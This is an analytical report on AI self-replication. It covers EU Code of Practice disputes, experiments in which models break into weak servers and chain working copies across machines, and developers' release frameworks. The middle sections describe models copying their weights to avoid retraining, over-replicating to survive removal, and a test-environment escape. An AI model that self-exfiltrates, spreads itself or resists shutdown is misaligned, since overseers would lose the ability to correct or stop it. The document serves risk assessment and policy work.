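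The drafters had explained in the third draft that they wanted the mandatory list to focus on risks specific to the most capable models. They considered some of the dropped risks serious, but thought that other parts of the AI Act and other EU laws, such as those on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better.

This is a fair reason to treat the risks differently. If an employer's AI system discriminates against applicants, regulators can identify the employer and order it to stop, but a model copying itself between hacked servers may have no identifiable operator. Still, the reply doesn't fully answer the legislators, because they were arguing about what the Act requires, and a gap in other laws doesn't settle that.

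The final text drops the division between "selected" and "other" risks and requires signatories to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. Loss of control still has a stronger position because it is one of four risks that signatories must assess in every case. The critics won more attention for fundamental rights without reducing the attention to replication. CDT Europe raised the concern that developers might spend time and money on one at the expense of the other, but it did not claim to have measured whether they do.

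### Critics who wanted stricter rules

Some safety specialists were pleased with the Code. Siméon Campos of SaferAI, which assesses AI companies' risk management, called it "pretty state-of-the-art" in the FAR.AI talk *The EU Code of Practice*. He praised its lists of dangerous capabilities and propensities, and approved of making loss of control one of four risks that developers could not ignore.

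ALLAI, a Dutch responsible-AI organisation that took part in the consultations, thought the Code was too weak. Its paper *GPAI Code of Practice* welcomed the new treatment of fundamental rights but objected to the idea of an acceptable systemic risk, and particularly to letting companies decide what was acceptable. ALLAI could see no non-commercial reason to release a model that had shown an ability "to evade human control", and wanted any company that did so to explain what public benefit justified the risk.

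ALLAI does not mention self-replication or single out open-weight releases, but its argument is strongest for a model that can replicate itself and whose weights nobody can recall.

A ban on any model that can replicate itself would be too broad, though. It would cover models like those that Pan and colleagues tested, which were already public. A regulator would have to distinguish copying to a device the model can already reach from breaking into new machines, paying for computing and surviving shutdowns. It would then be defining risk tiers, which ALLAI opposed. ALLAI's objection to developers setting the tiers would still hold, because a public authority could set them instead.

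The drafters had a legal reason for not demanding zero risk. The Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, not to eliminate every risk before release, and it requires the Code's measures to be proportionate to those risks. But the Act does not require that developers themselves choose the acceptable level of risk, so this legal reason addresses only part of ALLAI's complaint.

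ALLAI also wrote that the Code lets companies release risky models without model-specific reporting beforehand. That overstates the problem, and elsewhere in the same document ALLAI describes the Model Report that companies must submit. The real weakness is that companies can submit this report as late as the day of release.

The two sides also disagreed about which models to cover. The drafters worried that the threshold of 10^25 operations would soon catch too many models, while ALLAI worried that it would miss dangerous ones, such as a model trained with 10^24 operations that someone fine-tunes to produce manipulative content. For replication, ALLAI's concern matters more if small models can replicate, because more computers can run them, and the drafters' concern matters more if only the largest models can break into new machines and keep spreading. Experiments can help determine which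 is the case.

ALLAI shared Hugging Face's suspicion of the large developers. It complained that the organisers held several closed workshops with companies late in the process, and that the Code mainly formalised what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did. The European Commission describes a broad process, with over 1,400 participants, more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Many people could comment, but these figures don't measure whose comments changed the text. Large developers may have had more influence over how strict the Code is than over whether it mentions replication, because Recital 110 had already settled that.

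The drafters agreed with the stricter critics that the Code would not be enough by itself. In their statement accompanying the final text, they backed a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for implementing the Act overall. They also wanted a dedicated channel for whistleblowers and a team to follow developments in frontier AI, because nobody at the office had that job.

They had also asked for a way to update the Code in an emergency. In the third draft they said its purpose was to prevent an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm, but they had not worked out how it would operate. The European Commission has promised to review the Code at least every two years and says it may propose a faster process. An emergency update could stop developers from publishing more models like one that had started to spread, but it would not affect the copies already in circulation.

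### Who has to prove what

Further research could resolve some of these disputes by counting the small teams that train models above the threshold, measuring what an assessment costs, and testing whether open-weight models can spread between machines. Hugging Face based much of its case on the absence of scientific consensus, so strong results on replication should change its conclusion, at least for that part of the loss-of-control risk. They would not settle Kaplan's objection that the Code exceeds the Act, or the legislators' objection that it covers too little.

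The remaining disagreement is about what developers should do while the evidence is incomplete. Hugging Face's proposal would not require developers to assess loss of control until researchers had established it as a real hazard. NTIA had taken a similar approach to restrictions on weights. The Code instead follows the precautionary principle and requires developers to explain why the risk is acceptable. ALLAI would go further and require them to show that the release benefits the public.

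More caution can be reasonable without proof. Suppose a full assessment costs €1 million and has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing €10 billion in damage. The expected saving is also €1 million, so the assessment breaks even. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected saving is ten times the cost, and if it is one in 100,000, the saving is a tenth of the cost. Nobody has good estimates of the probability or the damage, which is why Hugging Face could call the exercise speculative and the drafters could call it precautionary while looking at the same facts.

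Regulators can reasonably require replication tests on weak evidence but demand stronger evidence before blocking a model's release. An unnecessary test wastes some staff time and computing, while an unnecessary restriction can deprive researchers and small businesses of a useful model. The Code partly follows this approach, since it requires developers to test for loss of control but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable for release.

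Hugging Face's proposed two-year wait would have been safer for closed models than for open ones. If the review had concluded that replication was a serious danger, the developer of a closed model could still have tested it and restricted access, but the developer of an open model could not have recalled weights released up to two years earlier.

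## What experiments on self-replication have found

Hugging Face had objected to the EU Code partly because researchers disagreed about whether loss of control was a real hazard. Evidence on self-replication began to appear while drafters were still writing the Code. Between December 2024 and October 2026, several groups told AI models to copy themselves and counted how often they succeeded. A few also tested whether models copy themselves without being asked.

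### Copying to a machine within reach

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the earliest complete successes. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They connected each model to an agent program that let it run commands, told it to replicate itself on the same computer, and did not intervene. Neither model refused in any of its ten trials, and Qwen produced a working copy in nine and Llama in five.

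These trials don't show that a model can spread, because the original and the copy shared one computer. In earlier tests with two computers on a local network, a model did copy itself from one to the other, but the researchers then moved to a single isolated machine for safety. Some of the failures were basic. In three trials Llama never found a way to replicate, for example because it failed to account for the copy needing a running model of its own. In another failed trial, a model shut down its own server while trying to fix a conflict.

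The same group's larger study, from March 2025, tested whether 32 models could copy themselves to a separate container. A container is an isolated environment that behaves much like another computer, although here both containers were on one physical server. Pan and colleagues found that 11 models succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best two, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5 32B, succeeded seven times each. With so few trials, their true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 89%. The smallest model to succeed had about 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. The paper gives that model's success rate as 10% in one place and 30% in another.

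The models had a lot of help. The prompt included the login details for the target machine, and each model's folder contained scripts for starting the model. The models did not have to find a machine, break into it or pay for it. The researchers did leave some required software off the list, so the models had to identify what was missing and install it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own flagship models and reported that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues suspected that those tests had not brought out everything the models could do, but couldn't check because the companies had not published enough detail about their agent software. The companies had also used different tasks from Pan and colleagues, including setting up a cloud account or a Bitcoin wallet, and installing a small model unrelated to the one under test.

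In the 2025 study, models that scored higher on LiveBench, a broad benchmark of general ability, tended to replicate successfully more often (a correlation of 0.69). No model with an average score below about 39 succeeded. This fits the view that replication is mostly ordinary computing work.

### Testing the component skills

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, breaks replication into parts. According to Air and colleagues, it has 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new computers, and staying there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families. That score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time would score about 50%.

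The often-repeated figure that AI self-replication ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025 comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It is based on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on these, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%.

The 60% figure measures success on simplified versions of separate steps, so it is not a model's chance of replicating. A real system would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. If the stages were independent, a system that passed each of four stages 60% of the time would complete all four about 13% of the time. The institute found that models were better at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, than at installing themselves and keeping their access. It judged them unlikely to succeed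 in real conditions.

### Breaking in before copying

In experiments from May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI abilities, combined the steps. Unlike the Fudan researchers, they did not give the agent access to the target.

In most runs, one container held the agent and the model's files, and a second ran a small web application with a single planted security flaw. A single prompt told the agent to take control of the second container and get a copy of the model working there. The agent could run any command without approval. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. The researchers did more than 1,000 runs with 22 versions of the prompt.

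The open-weight models copied their own weights. The closed models, Claude and GPT, could not access theirs, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their results are therefore not self-replication in the strict sense, but Air and colleagues included them to estimate how well open models might do once they catch up.

| Model | Working replicas | Share of non-refusing runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
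| Qwen3.5-122B (open) | 9 | 19% of 47 | 7% of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (open) | 0 | 0% of 25 | 0% of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B (open) | 4 | 13% of 31 | 13% of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open) | 16 | 33% of 48 | 27% of 59 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% of 36 | 6% of 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% of 37 | 14% of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% of 36 | 72% of 40 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% of 47 | 0% of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0 | 0% of 85 | 0% of 127 |
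| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% of 36 | 15% of 82 |

Success rates rose quickly. The rate was 6% for Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, and 81% for Opus 4.6, released nine months later. Qwen3.6-35B has the same number of parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, which never succeeded.

Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4's success rate of 33%, even though it runs on a single A100 processor. The comparison isn't exact, because Qwen had a second agent to do the copying and a smaller set of files to move, while GPT-5.4 did everything in one session and had to install a model more than four times as large. The samples are also small, so Qwen's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%, and GPT-5.4's from 20% to 50%.

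Whether to count refusals depends on who is using the model. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its nine successes are 7% of all runs but 19% of those in which it tried. The lower figure is the success rate for the model as Alibaba released it, given this mix of prompts. The higher figure is more relevant to someone who intends to release a worm, because they can reword the request or train the refusals away. The refusal rate also varied by target, from 62% with the first to zero with the second and 78% with the third. Air and colleagues suspected that the third target's name was causing refusals, so they made another version with a different name.

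For many models, breaking into the target was easier than installing the copy. GPT-5 took full control of the target in 45 of the 47 runs it did not refuse, but never got a replica running. Opus 4 took control in all 36 runs and produced two replicas. Qwen3.5-122B took control in 30 of 47 runs but started a second agent in only 15 of those, and that agent found the model's files in 12.

This pattern partly reflects how weak the targets were. When a model agreed to the task and started the second agent but still failed, it was usually because a file transfer timed out or the session contained more text than the model could handle. Better agent software might fix both problems without any change to the weights. Air and colleagues did not optimise their software or retrain any model for the task, so a determined person might get higher success rates.

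### From one copy to a chain

A population of copies can grow only if the copies can also replicate. To test whether they can, Air and colleagues saved the state of machines on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and used them to attack new targets. Excluding refusals, the model succeeded in 9 of 47 runs (about 19%) at the first hop, 10 of 114 (about 9%) at the second and 6 of 94 (about 6%) at the third.

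If the hops are independent and each copy gets one try, the chance of completing all three is the product of the rates:

9/47 × 10/114 × 6/94 ≈ 0.0011, or about 0.1%.

That is roughly one chain in 930. Counting refusals lowers the rate to about one in 11,000, mostly because the model often refused at the third hop.

But a copy that fails can usually try again. If the success rate for one try is p, the chance of at least one success in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With ten tries at each hop, the chances of success at the three hops become 88%, 60% and 48%, and the chance of completing the whole chain rises from 0.1% to about 26%. With 30 tries at each hop, it is about 81%. The three hops together would take about 32 tries on average. At 30 to 60 minutes per try, that is 16 to 32 hours if the copies make them one at a time.

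Retries help less if the attempts are not independent. A model that fails because it doesn't understand a particular system may fail there every time, and an early failure may alert the owner. But a population of copies can grow even if any particular chain fails, because each copy can try several machines. With ten days of uninterrupted tries, a copy would need a success rate of only one in 240 to replace itself, and even the 6% rate at the third hop is about 15 times that. The copy would still need a supply of equally weak machines.

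Air and colleagues also ran a chain on rented virtual machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the Canadian machine. The model broke into the American machine, installed itself and started the copy, which did the same to the Finnish machine, and the copy there did the same to the Indian one. Each target had a different flaw. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, an average of about 54 minutes each, and the last copy was still working when the researchers stopped the experiment. The run shows that the process can work over long distances and without the saved machine states, but one completed chain is not enough to estimate a success rate.

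### How the tests were easier than the internet

Air and colleagues made the targets deliberately weak. Each had one simple flaw and none of the defences a company might use, such as intrusion detection or limits on repeated requests. Once inside the application, the agent could find a login for the whole machine. Real web applications rarely expose such logins, so an attacker would usually need several more steps.

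In the main experiments, the prompt also gave the agent the target's address. In the four-machine chain, the researchers set up each machine so that the same name led to the next target. Every target had suitable processors and enough disk space, so the agent never had to search for usable machines, which Air and colleagues consider the main bottleneck.

Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* doubted that the results showed an immediate threat. They said that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would produce a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Watkins, thought that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. He considered human attackers a more immediate worry than AI systems "roaming the internet".

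The objection about size is convincing for the largest models but weaker for small open ones. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 gigabytes in a common 16-bit format. That is far larger than an ordinary worm, but a company that works with AI may routinely move files of that size. A network without monitoring would not detect the transfer.

Finally, the agents in these experiments replicated because the researchers told them to, so the results measure capability and not propensity.

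### Copies that nobody asked for

In 2025, Pan and colleagues tried to test whether a model would copy itself without being told to. They gave Qwen2.5 72B a file announcing that its system would be permanently shut down for an upgrade, and told it to read the file and "try to maintain the system's persistent operation". The model copied itself to another server. The researchers call this self-exfiltration without explicit instructions, but an instruction to keep the system running comes close to asking for a copy. They describe a successful case but don't report how often the model copied itself.

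In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a larger test of 21 models, counting versions with and without step-by-step reasoning separately. Each model operated a service on a Kubernetes cluster, a group of computers whose software can run several copies of a service at once. The models already had permission to add copies, but their instructions did not mention replication.

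In one scenario, the service was overloaded and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. Adding copies was a reasonable solution, and about three were enough, so the researchers counted how often a model made more than it needed. In another, an automatic process kept removing copies, and the agent had to keep the service available. Each model had ten trials per scenario.

| Model | Trials with too many copies, under heavy load | Trials with too many copies, under threat of removal |
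|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |

The ranking of Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 reversed when the scenario changed. A developer who tested only one scenario could have concluded that either model was safe, depending on which scenario they used.

Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication, but their detailed results support a more modest claim. Under heavy load, 14 of the 21 agents made too many copies at least once, and only seven did so in at least half their trials. Under threat of removal, 11 did so at least once and eight in at least half their trials.

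The researchers also told some agents not to use any cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini then made copies in two of ten trials, down from nine. When they added that failure would lead to its shutdown, it made copies in three. They take this as a sign that a threat to survival can override a restriction, but a difference of one trial could easily be chance. They also write that the Claude models stopped replicating completely. Their results table shows this for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it shows Claude Sonnet 4 still making copies in every trial.

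Making too many copies on a cluster that the agent is supposed to manage is very different from spreading to other people's computers. For the closed models, the copies were new instances of the agent program, without the weights, and still relied on the developer's servers. The removal scenario comes closer to loss of control, because the best response was to set up a new deployment that the automatic process would not delete. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in seven of ten trials, but it had been instructed to keep the service available.

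Stronger evidence of propensity comes from experiments under unusual conditions. Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control. These results show that a model can have the propensity under certain conditions, but not how often those conditions occur in ordinary use.

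The UK AI Security Institute found no spontaneous attempts at self-replication. This is compatible with Zhang and colleagues' results, because the agents in Zhang and colleagues' study were doing a job in which adding copies was normal. The institute's review covers models released up to October 2025, so it can't rule out the behaviour in later ones.

### Later tests on more and cheaper machines

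By August 2026, researchers from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow had built a prototype worm that uses open-weight models. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 467*, the worm breaks into computers and uses their processors to run the model that plans the next infection. It therefore does not need an account that an AI company could close.

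Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) then tested whether models could spread across much cheaper internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. A model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests.

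Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They expected such a replicator to spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point. If the number doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month.

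*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) emphasised that these models are cheap and freely available. *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Reuters, 2026) noted that Anthropic had removed some security steps from the tests. Critics cited in *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (The Dispute Index, 2026) also complained that the controlling model ran elsewhere, and denied that the experiments showed self-replication.

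The most important complaint is about the controlling model. If the devices depend on a model running on another computer, someone can stop them by switching that computer off, which would remove the main advantage of spreading across thousands of devices. Anthropic also sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in how governments view open-weight ones. Its forecast is best treated as a reason for independent researchers to repeat the tests on unmodified devices.

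### Cases outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an AI system copying its own weights to a new computer and running there outside an experiment. In October, Zhou and Freeman said that small replicators that carry their own weights might soon be possible.

Several incidents had some elements of self-replication. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Mythos found real security flaws and escaped its test environment, but did not transfer its weights or replicate. Zhang and colleagues mention a misconfigured agent that kept adding copies without control, though only on the user's own cluster, which the user had given it access to.

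An agent could also spread without copying any model weights. The Alignment Forum post *personality self replicators* points out that a few text files define an agent like OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that uses a language model for its reasoning. Copying those files is far easier than copying a model. The developer of a closed model could still block the new agent's access, but an agent that uses an open-weight model could switch to another host or to a private copy of the model.

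The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence against a large outbreak, which would probably leave victims, unusual network traffic and unexplained computing bills. It is weaker evidence against small outbreaks, because a single copy on a neglected server might go unnoticed.

### NTIA's two reasons for doubt

In its 2024 report, NTIA called loss of control speculative mainly because known systems lacked the necessary capabilities and people were not giving AI enough permissions and resources (endnote 7).

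Lack of capability is a much weaker reason to discount the risk than it was in 2023, when agents in METR's tests fell far short of replicating. By May 2026, an open model that fits on one processor could break into a vulnerable server and set up a working copy in a third of the runs in which it did not refuse. In the illustrative grid based on NTIA's template, such models have passed the stage of copying themselves to a machine they can already reach. For a model that needs one server with data-centre processors, passing that stage would already justify asking cloud companies to check their customers and look for unauthorised models.

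The same models have reached only part of the next stage, at which restricting weights becomes an option. They can break into a machine when given its address, but Air and colleagues did not test whether they could find suitable targets across the internet. Zhou and Freeman cite an experiment on a smaller version of that problem, in which agents scanned their own network for machines to infect. None of these experiments showed a model paying its own costs for long or recovering after defenders tried to remove it. NTIA's statement that harm would require abilities beyond any known system is therefore no longer true of replication itself, though it may still be true of a lasting, self-supporting population.

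The researchers gave their agents every permission they needed, so the experiments can't show how far the permissions reason has weakened. Zhang and colleagues argue that many individual developers similarly run agents with direct control on their own clusters, without the access rules that large companies use, but they don't estimate how many agents run this way. The resource requirement is easier to measure, and it has fallen. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded more often than Qwen3.5-122B on hardware that costs about a fifth to a quarter as much to rent.

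## Developers' release rules: replication as a threshold, then often not

Neither EU nor US law specifies a test result that bars a developer from publishing weights. Whether a model's success on a replication test delays its release therefore depends mostly on the developer's own safety framework.

Under a framework, the developer chooses which dangers to track and describes, for each one, a level of ability that would be too dangerous without extra protection. It then picks tests that should give warning before a model reaches that level. If the tests give that warning, the developer must not release the model until certain safeguards are in place. The developer can also test for dangers that are not on its list, but those results don't oblige it to do anything.

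The safeguards that closed developers mostly rely on, such as filters, monitoring and protection against theft, do little once the weights are public. A rule that requires these safeguards therefore comes close to banning open-weight releases.

### Anthropic's threshold becomes a checkpoint

Anthropic issued the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels and required stronger protection at each higher level. A model reached the third level if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate autonomously. Anthropic then had to protect the weights well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them, and meet stricter safety conditions before deploying the model.

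The replication test had five tasks. The model had to exploit a flaw in a web application, attack a database, add a backdoor to an open model, set up an imitation of Anthropic's service, and write a simple worm that used a language model to spread to unpatched computers. When Anthropic tested Claude 3 in early 2024, a model passed a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of attempts, and passing at least half the tasks counted as a warning. Claude 3 Opus failed at least three of the five.

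Anthropic deliberately set the bar low to get an early warning. If three of the tasks were necessary steps in replication, and a model managed each of them a tenth of the time, it would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts. The low bar also meant that Anthropic might need expensive security for a model that was far from able to sustain a population of copies.

In the second version of the policy, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the replication threshold with a "checkpoint" for autonomy. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic then evaluates it further and speeds up work on safeguards, but the model does not automatically move to a higher level. Anthropic described the checkpoint as a step towards automated AI research and other abilities that might deserve similar attention, such as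 replication. The autonomy threshold that triggered stronger safeguards was now automated AI research.

The checkpoint measures general skill at software work, a reasonable early sign because replication consists largely of such work. But it does not directly test whether a model can find a machine, install itself and stay there. Models also approached the checkpoint quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5, ten months after Anthropic wrote the second version, the model could complete tasks at the lower end of the checkpoint's range half the time, by METR's measure.

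The third version, from 2026, apparently has no replication threshold. Anthropic loosened its commitments, arguing that a pause on its part would do little good if competitors carried on. That argument applies equally to every danger in the policy, so it is no reason to think that replication had become less serious. Later that year Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, warned that small self-replicating models might soon be possible.

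Anthropic can still slow down without a threshold. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safety work. But such delays are voluntary, and a written threshold is supposed to make them harder to skip.

### OpenAI's research category

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risks. A model that could survive and replicate in the wild at a profit without human direction would be rated critical, the most severe level. OpenAI committed to releasing only models rated medium or lower after safeguards were applied, and to halting development of any model still rated critical.

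OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025. Under the new version, a danger can hold up a release only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what was already possible, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement met these five criteria. It moved "autonomous replication and adaptation" to a separate list of research categories. OpenAI studies these categories, but they don't hold up releases because, in its view, they don't yet meet all five criteria.

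OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that replication was impossible to measure, since Pan and colleagues had already counted working copies. It had a better case that the step from a working copy to severe harm was still theoretical, because no experiment had shown copies paying their own costs or surviving a serious attempt to remove them.

OpenAI also defined the research category narrowly, as harm that a replicating model could cause without using abilities tracked elsewhere. A model that spread by hacking would come under cybersecurity, where a high rating requires safeguards before release. That category covers much of what someone releasing a worm would want. But the high rating is for models that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or find and exploit useful flaws on their own. The servers in the experiments by Air and colleagues were deliberately weak. A model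 might spread across thousands of neglected machines without receiving a high rating.

### Open weights from OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI applied the new framework to its open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described the main safety study in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. As well as testing the version they planned to publish, they retrained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could run code.

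The retrained model did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the high rating in both areas. Compared with other open models, it might have added slightly to biological capabilities but did not advance them substantially. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The study did not test whether gpt-oss could replicate. The hacking challenges covered one skill that replication might require, but the researchers did not train the model to install and start copies of itself or measure how often it could do so. This omission follows from the framework, which no longer treated replication as a danger that could block the release.

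The method would suit replication well. A developer could train its model to set up copies, give it good agent software, and count the working replicas before publishing anything. Casper and colleagues argue that developers need such tests because even harmless retraining can weaken a model's safeguards. They also cite Wallace and colleagues' finding that filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, although other researchers have used filtering to significantly reduce models' knowledge of biological risks. It is still unclear whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to cyber defence, and replication raises the same difficulty.

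Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Under it, Meta would not release a model rated high risk and would stop developing one rated critical. The framework did not list replication or loss of control among the catastrophic outcomes it was meant to prevent. A self-spreading model might have come under one of the cybersecurity outcomes, the fully automated compromise of a company network protected to best-practice standards. Such a network is a much harder target than the machines on which researchers have demonstrated replication. Under its own rules, Meta could therefore have released a model able to spread among poorly protected servers.

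### The Shanghai laboratory's yellow zone

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a research institute, kept replication as a separate danger in the risk management framework it wrote in 2025 with Concordia AI, a safety consultancy based in Beijing. The framework analyses each danger by where a model runs, who or what might cause the harm, and which abilities would make it possible.

For each danger, it sets a yellow line, which is an early warning, and a red line, which marks an intolerable outcome. The green zone is below the yellow line, and developers can deploy a model there routinely and keep monitoring it. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk enough.

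In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory applied these zones to 18 models, 13 of which had open weights. Its definition of self-replication requires an agent to copy its weights, application code and software environment to other machines or clusters without human supervision. No model crossed a red line for any danger. Most were in the green zone for self-replication, and the exceptions were all reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering.

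Only reasoning models reached the yellow zone, so the four Llama models and the three Qwen2.5 models must have been green. Eight models can reason step by step and so could have been yellow: the two Claude models, the newer Qwen3 models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, DeepSeek's R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini.

The green ratings are surprising given earlier experiments at Fudan University, where Pan and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B had produced working copies of themselves. The title of their paper announced that such systems had passed the "self-replicating red line". Seven months later, the Shanghai laboratory put both models in the green zone. The two groups defined "red line" differently. Pan and colleagues considered it crossed once a model made a single working copy of itself, while the Shanghai laboratory reserved the term for an intolerable outcome,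 which also depends on where the model runs and who is using it. A government that wrote "must not cross the red line on self-replication" into law would have to choose between these definitions, and its choice would determine whether such a law would have allowed Alibaba and Meta to publish the models.

Controlled deployment is also hard to apply to models whose weights are public. Anyone could already download four of the eight reasoning models: R1, QwQ-32B and two versions of Qwen3. If any of these was rated yellow, its developer could no longer control who used it, and could only keep the next version on its own servers until better safeguards were ready. The rating did not oblige the developer to do this, since the laboratory that issued it had developed none of the 18 models.

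An updated evaluation, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), still includes self-replication among the five dangers it focuses on. The others are cyberattacks, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, and uncontrolled AI research.

### DeepSeek's three tiers

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The policy is apparently the first from a leading Chinese developer to specify when the company would not publish a model's weights. The document's status is uncertain. It had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by the next day, according to the news site Guancha (观察者网), whose article *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) relied on copies that other people had saved.

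DeepSeek reaffirmed in the summary that it would keep publishing weights. It also made publishing a model's weights a separate decision from offering the model through its website and API, so approval for online use does not cover an open release.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that loss of control includes autonomous self-replication and self-improvement. The longer Chinese accounts describe loss of control only in general terms, so it is safer to treat replication as a risk DeepSeek has said it will consider than as one with its own tier.

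DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight models and with the leading closed ones. It does this separately for each danger, because a model that is mediocre overall could still lead in one dangerous ability. 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, gives the conditions for each tier:

- L1 is for models below the strongest open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish their weights after its usual assessment.
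- L2 is for models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but not the closed frontier. DeepSeek must analyse how close they are to its red lines, apply safeguards, test them without guardrails and consider releasing them in stages. Its ethics committee must also approve.
- L3 is for models that match or exceed the closed frontier. DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line, and the company has documented that margin internally.

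Suppose DeepSeek measured loss of control only by how often a model sets up a working copy of itself. If the best open model succeeded in 30% of trials and the best closed model in 80%, a new model at 20% would be L1, one at 50% would be L2, and one at 85% would be L3.

If DeepSeek then published the 50% model, that model would become the new reference for open models. A later model at 45% would be L1, though it would have been L2 a few weeks earlier. Judging releases by marginal risk alone thus loosens the requirements for a given level of ability as open models improve, without anyone deciding that this level is safe. DeepSeek partly addresses this weakness by requiring staff to record a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. Liu also notes that L1 models still have to pass the applicable safety tests.

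The comparison can also leave out differences in hardware. A small model that replicates in 25% of trials on an ordinary computer would rank below a large one that replicates in 30% on a specialised server, even though the small one could be more dangerous.

L3 is the strictest tier because it adds an absolute limit to the comparison. DeepSeek bases its red lines on the second version of the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory, which has five types of red line across the four dangers. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgment to decide how large the margin must be, and it has not promised to publish the full analysis. Outsiders could learn that DeepSeek found a margin without being able to check whether it was adequate.

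The ethics committee has at least seven members, from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. The people who evaluate models work in a separate part of DeepSeek from those who manage releases, which should make it harder for a product team to influence a test. The final decision still belongs to a committee that includes people with a commercial interest in the release.

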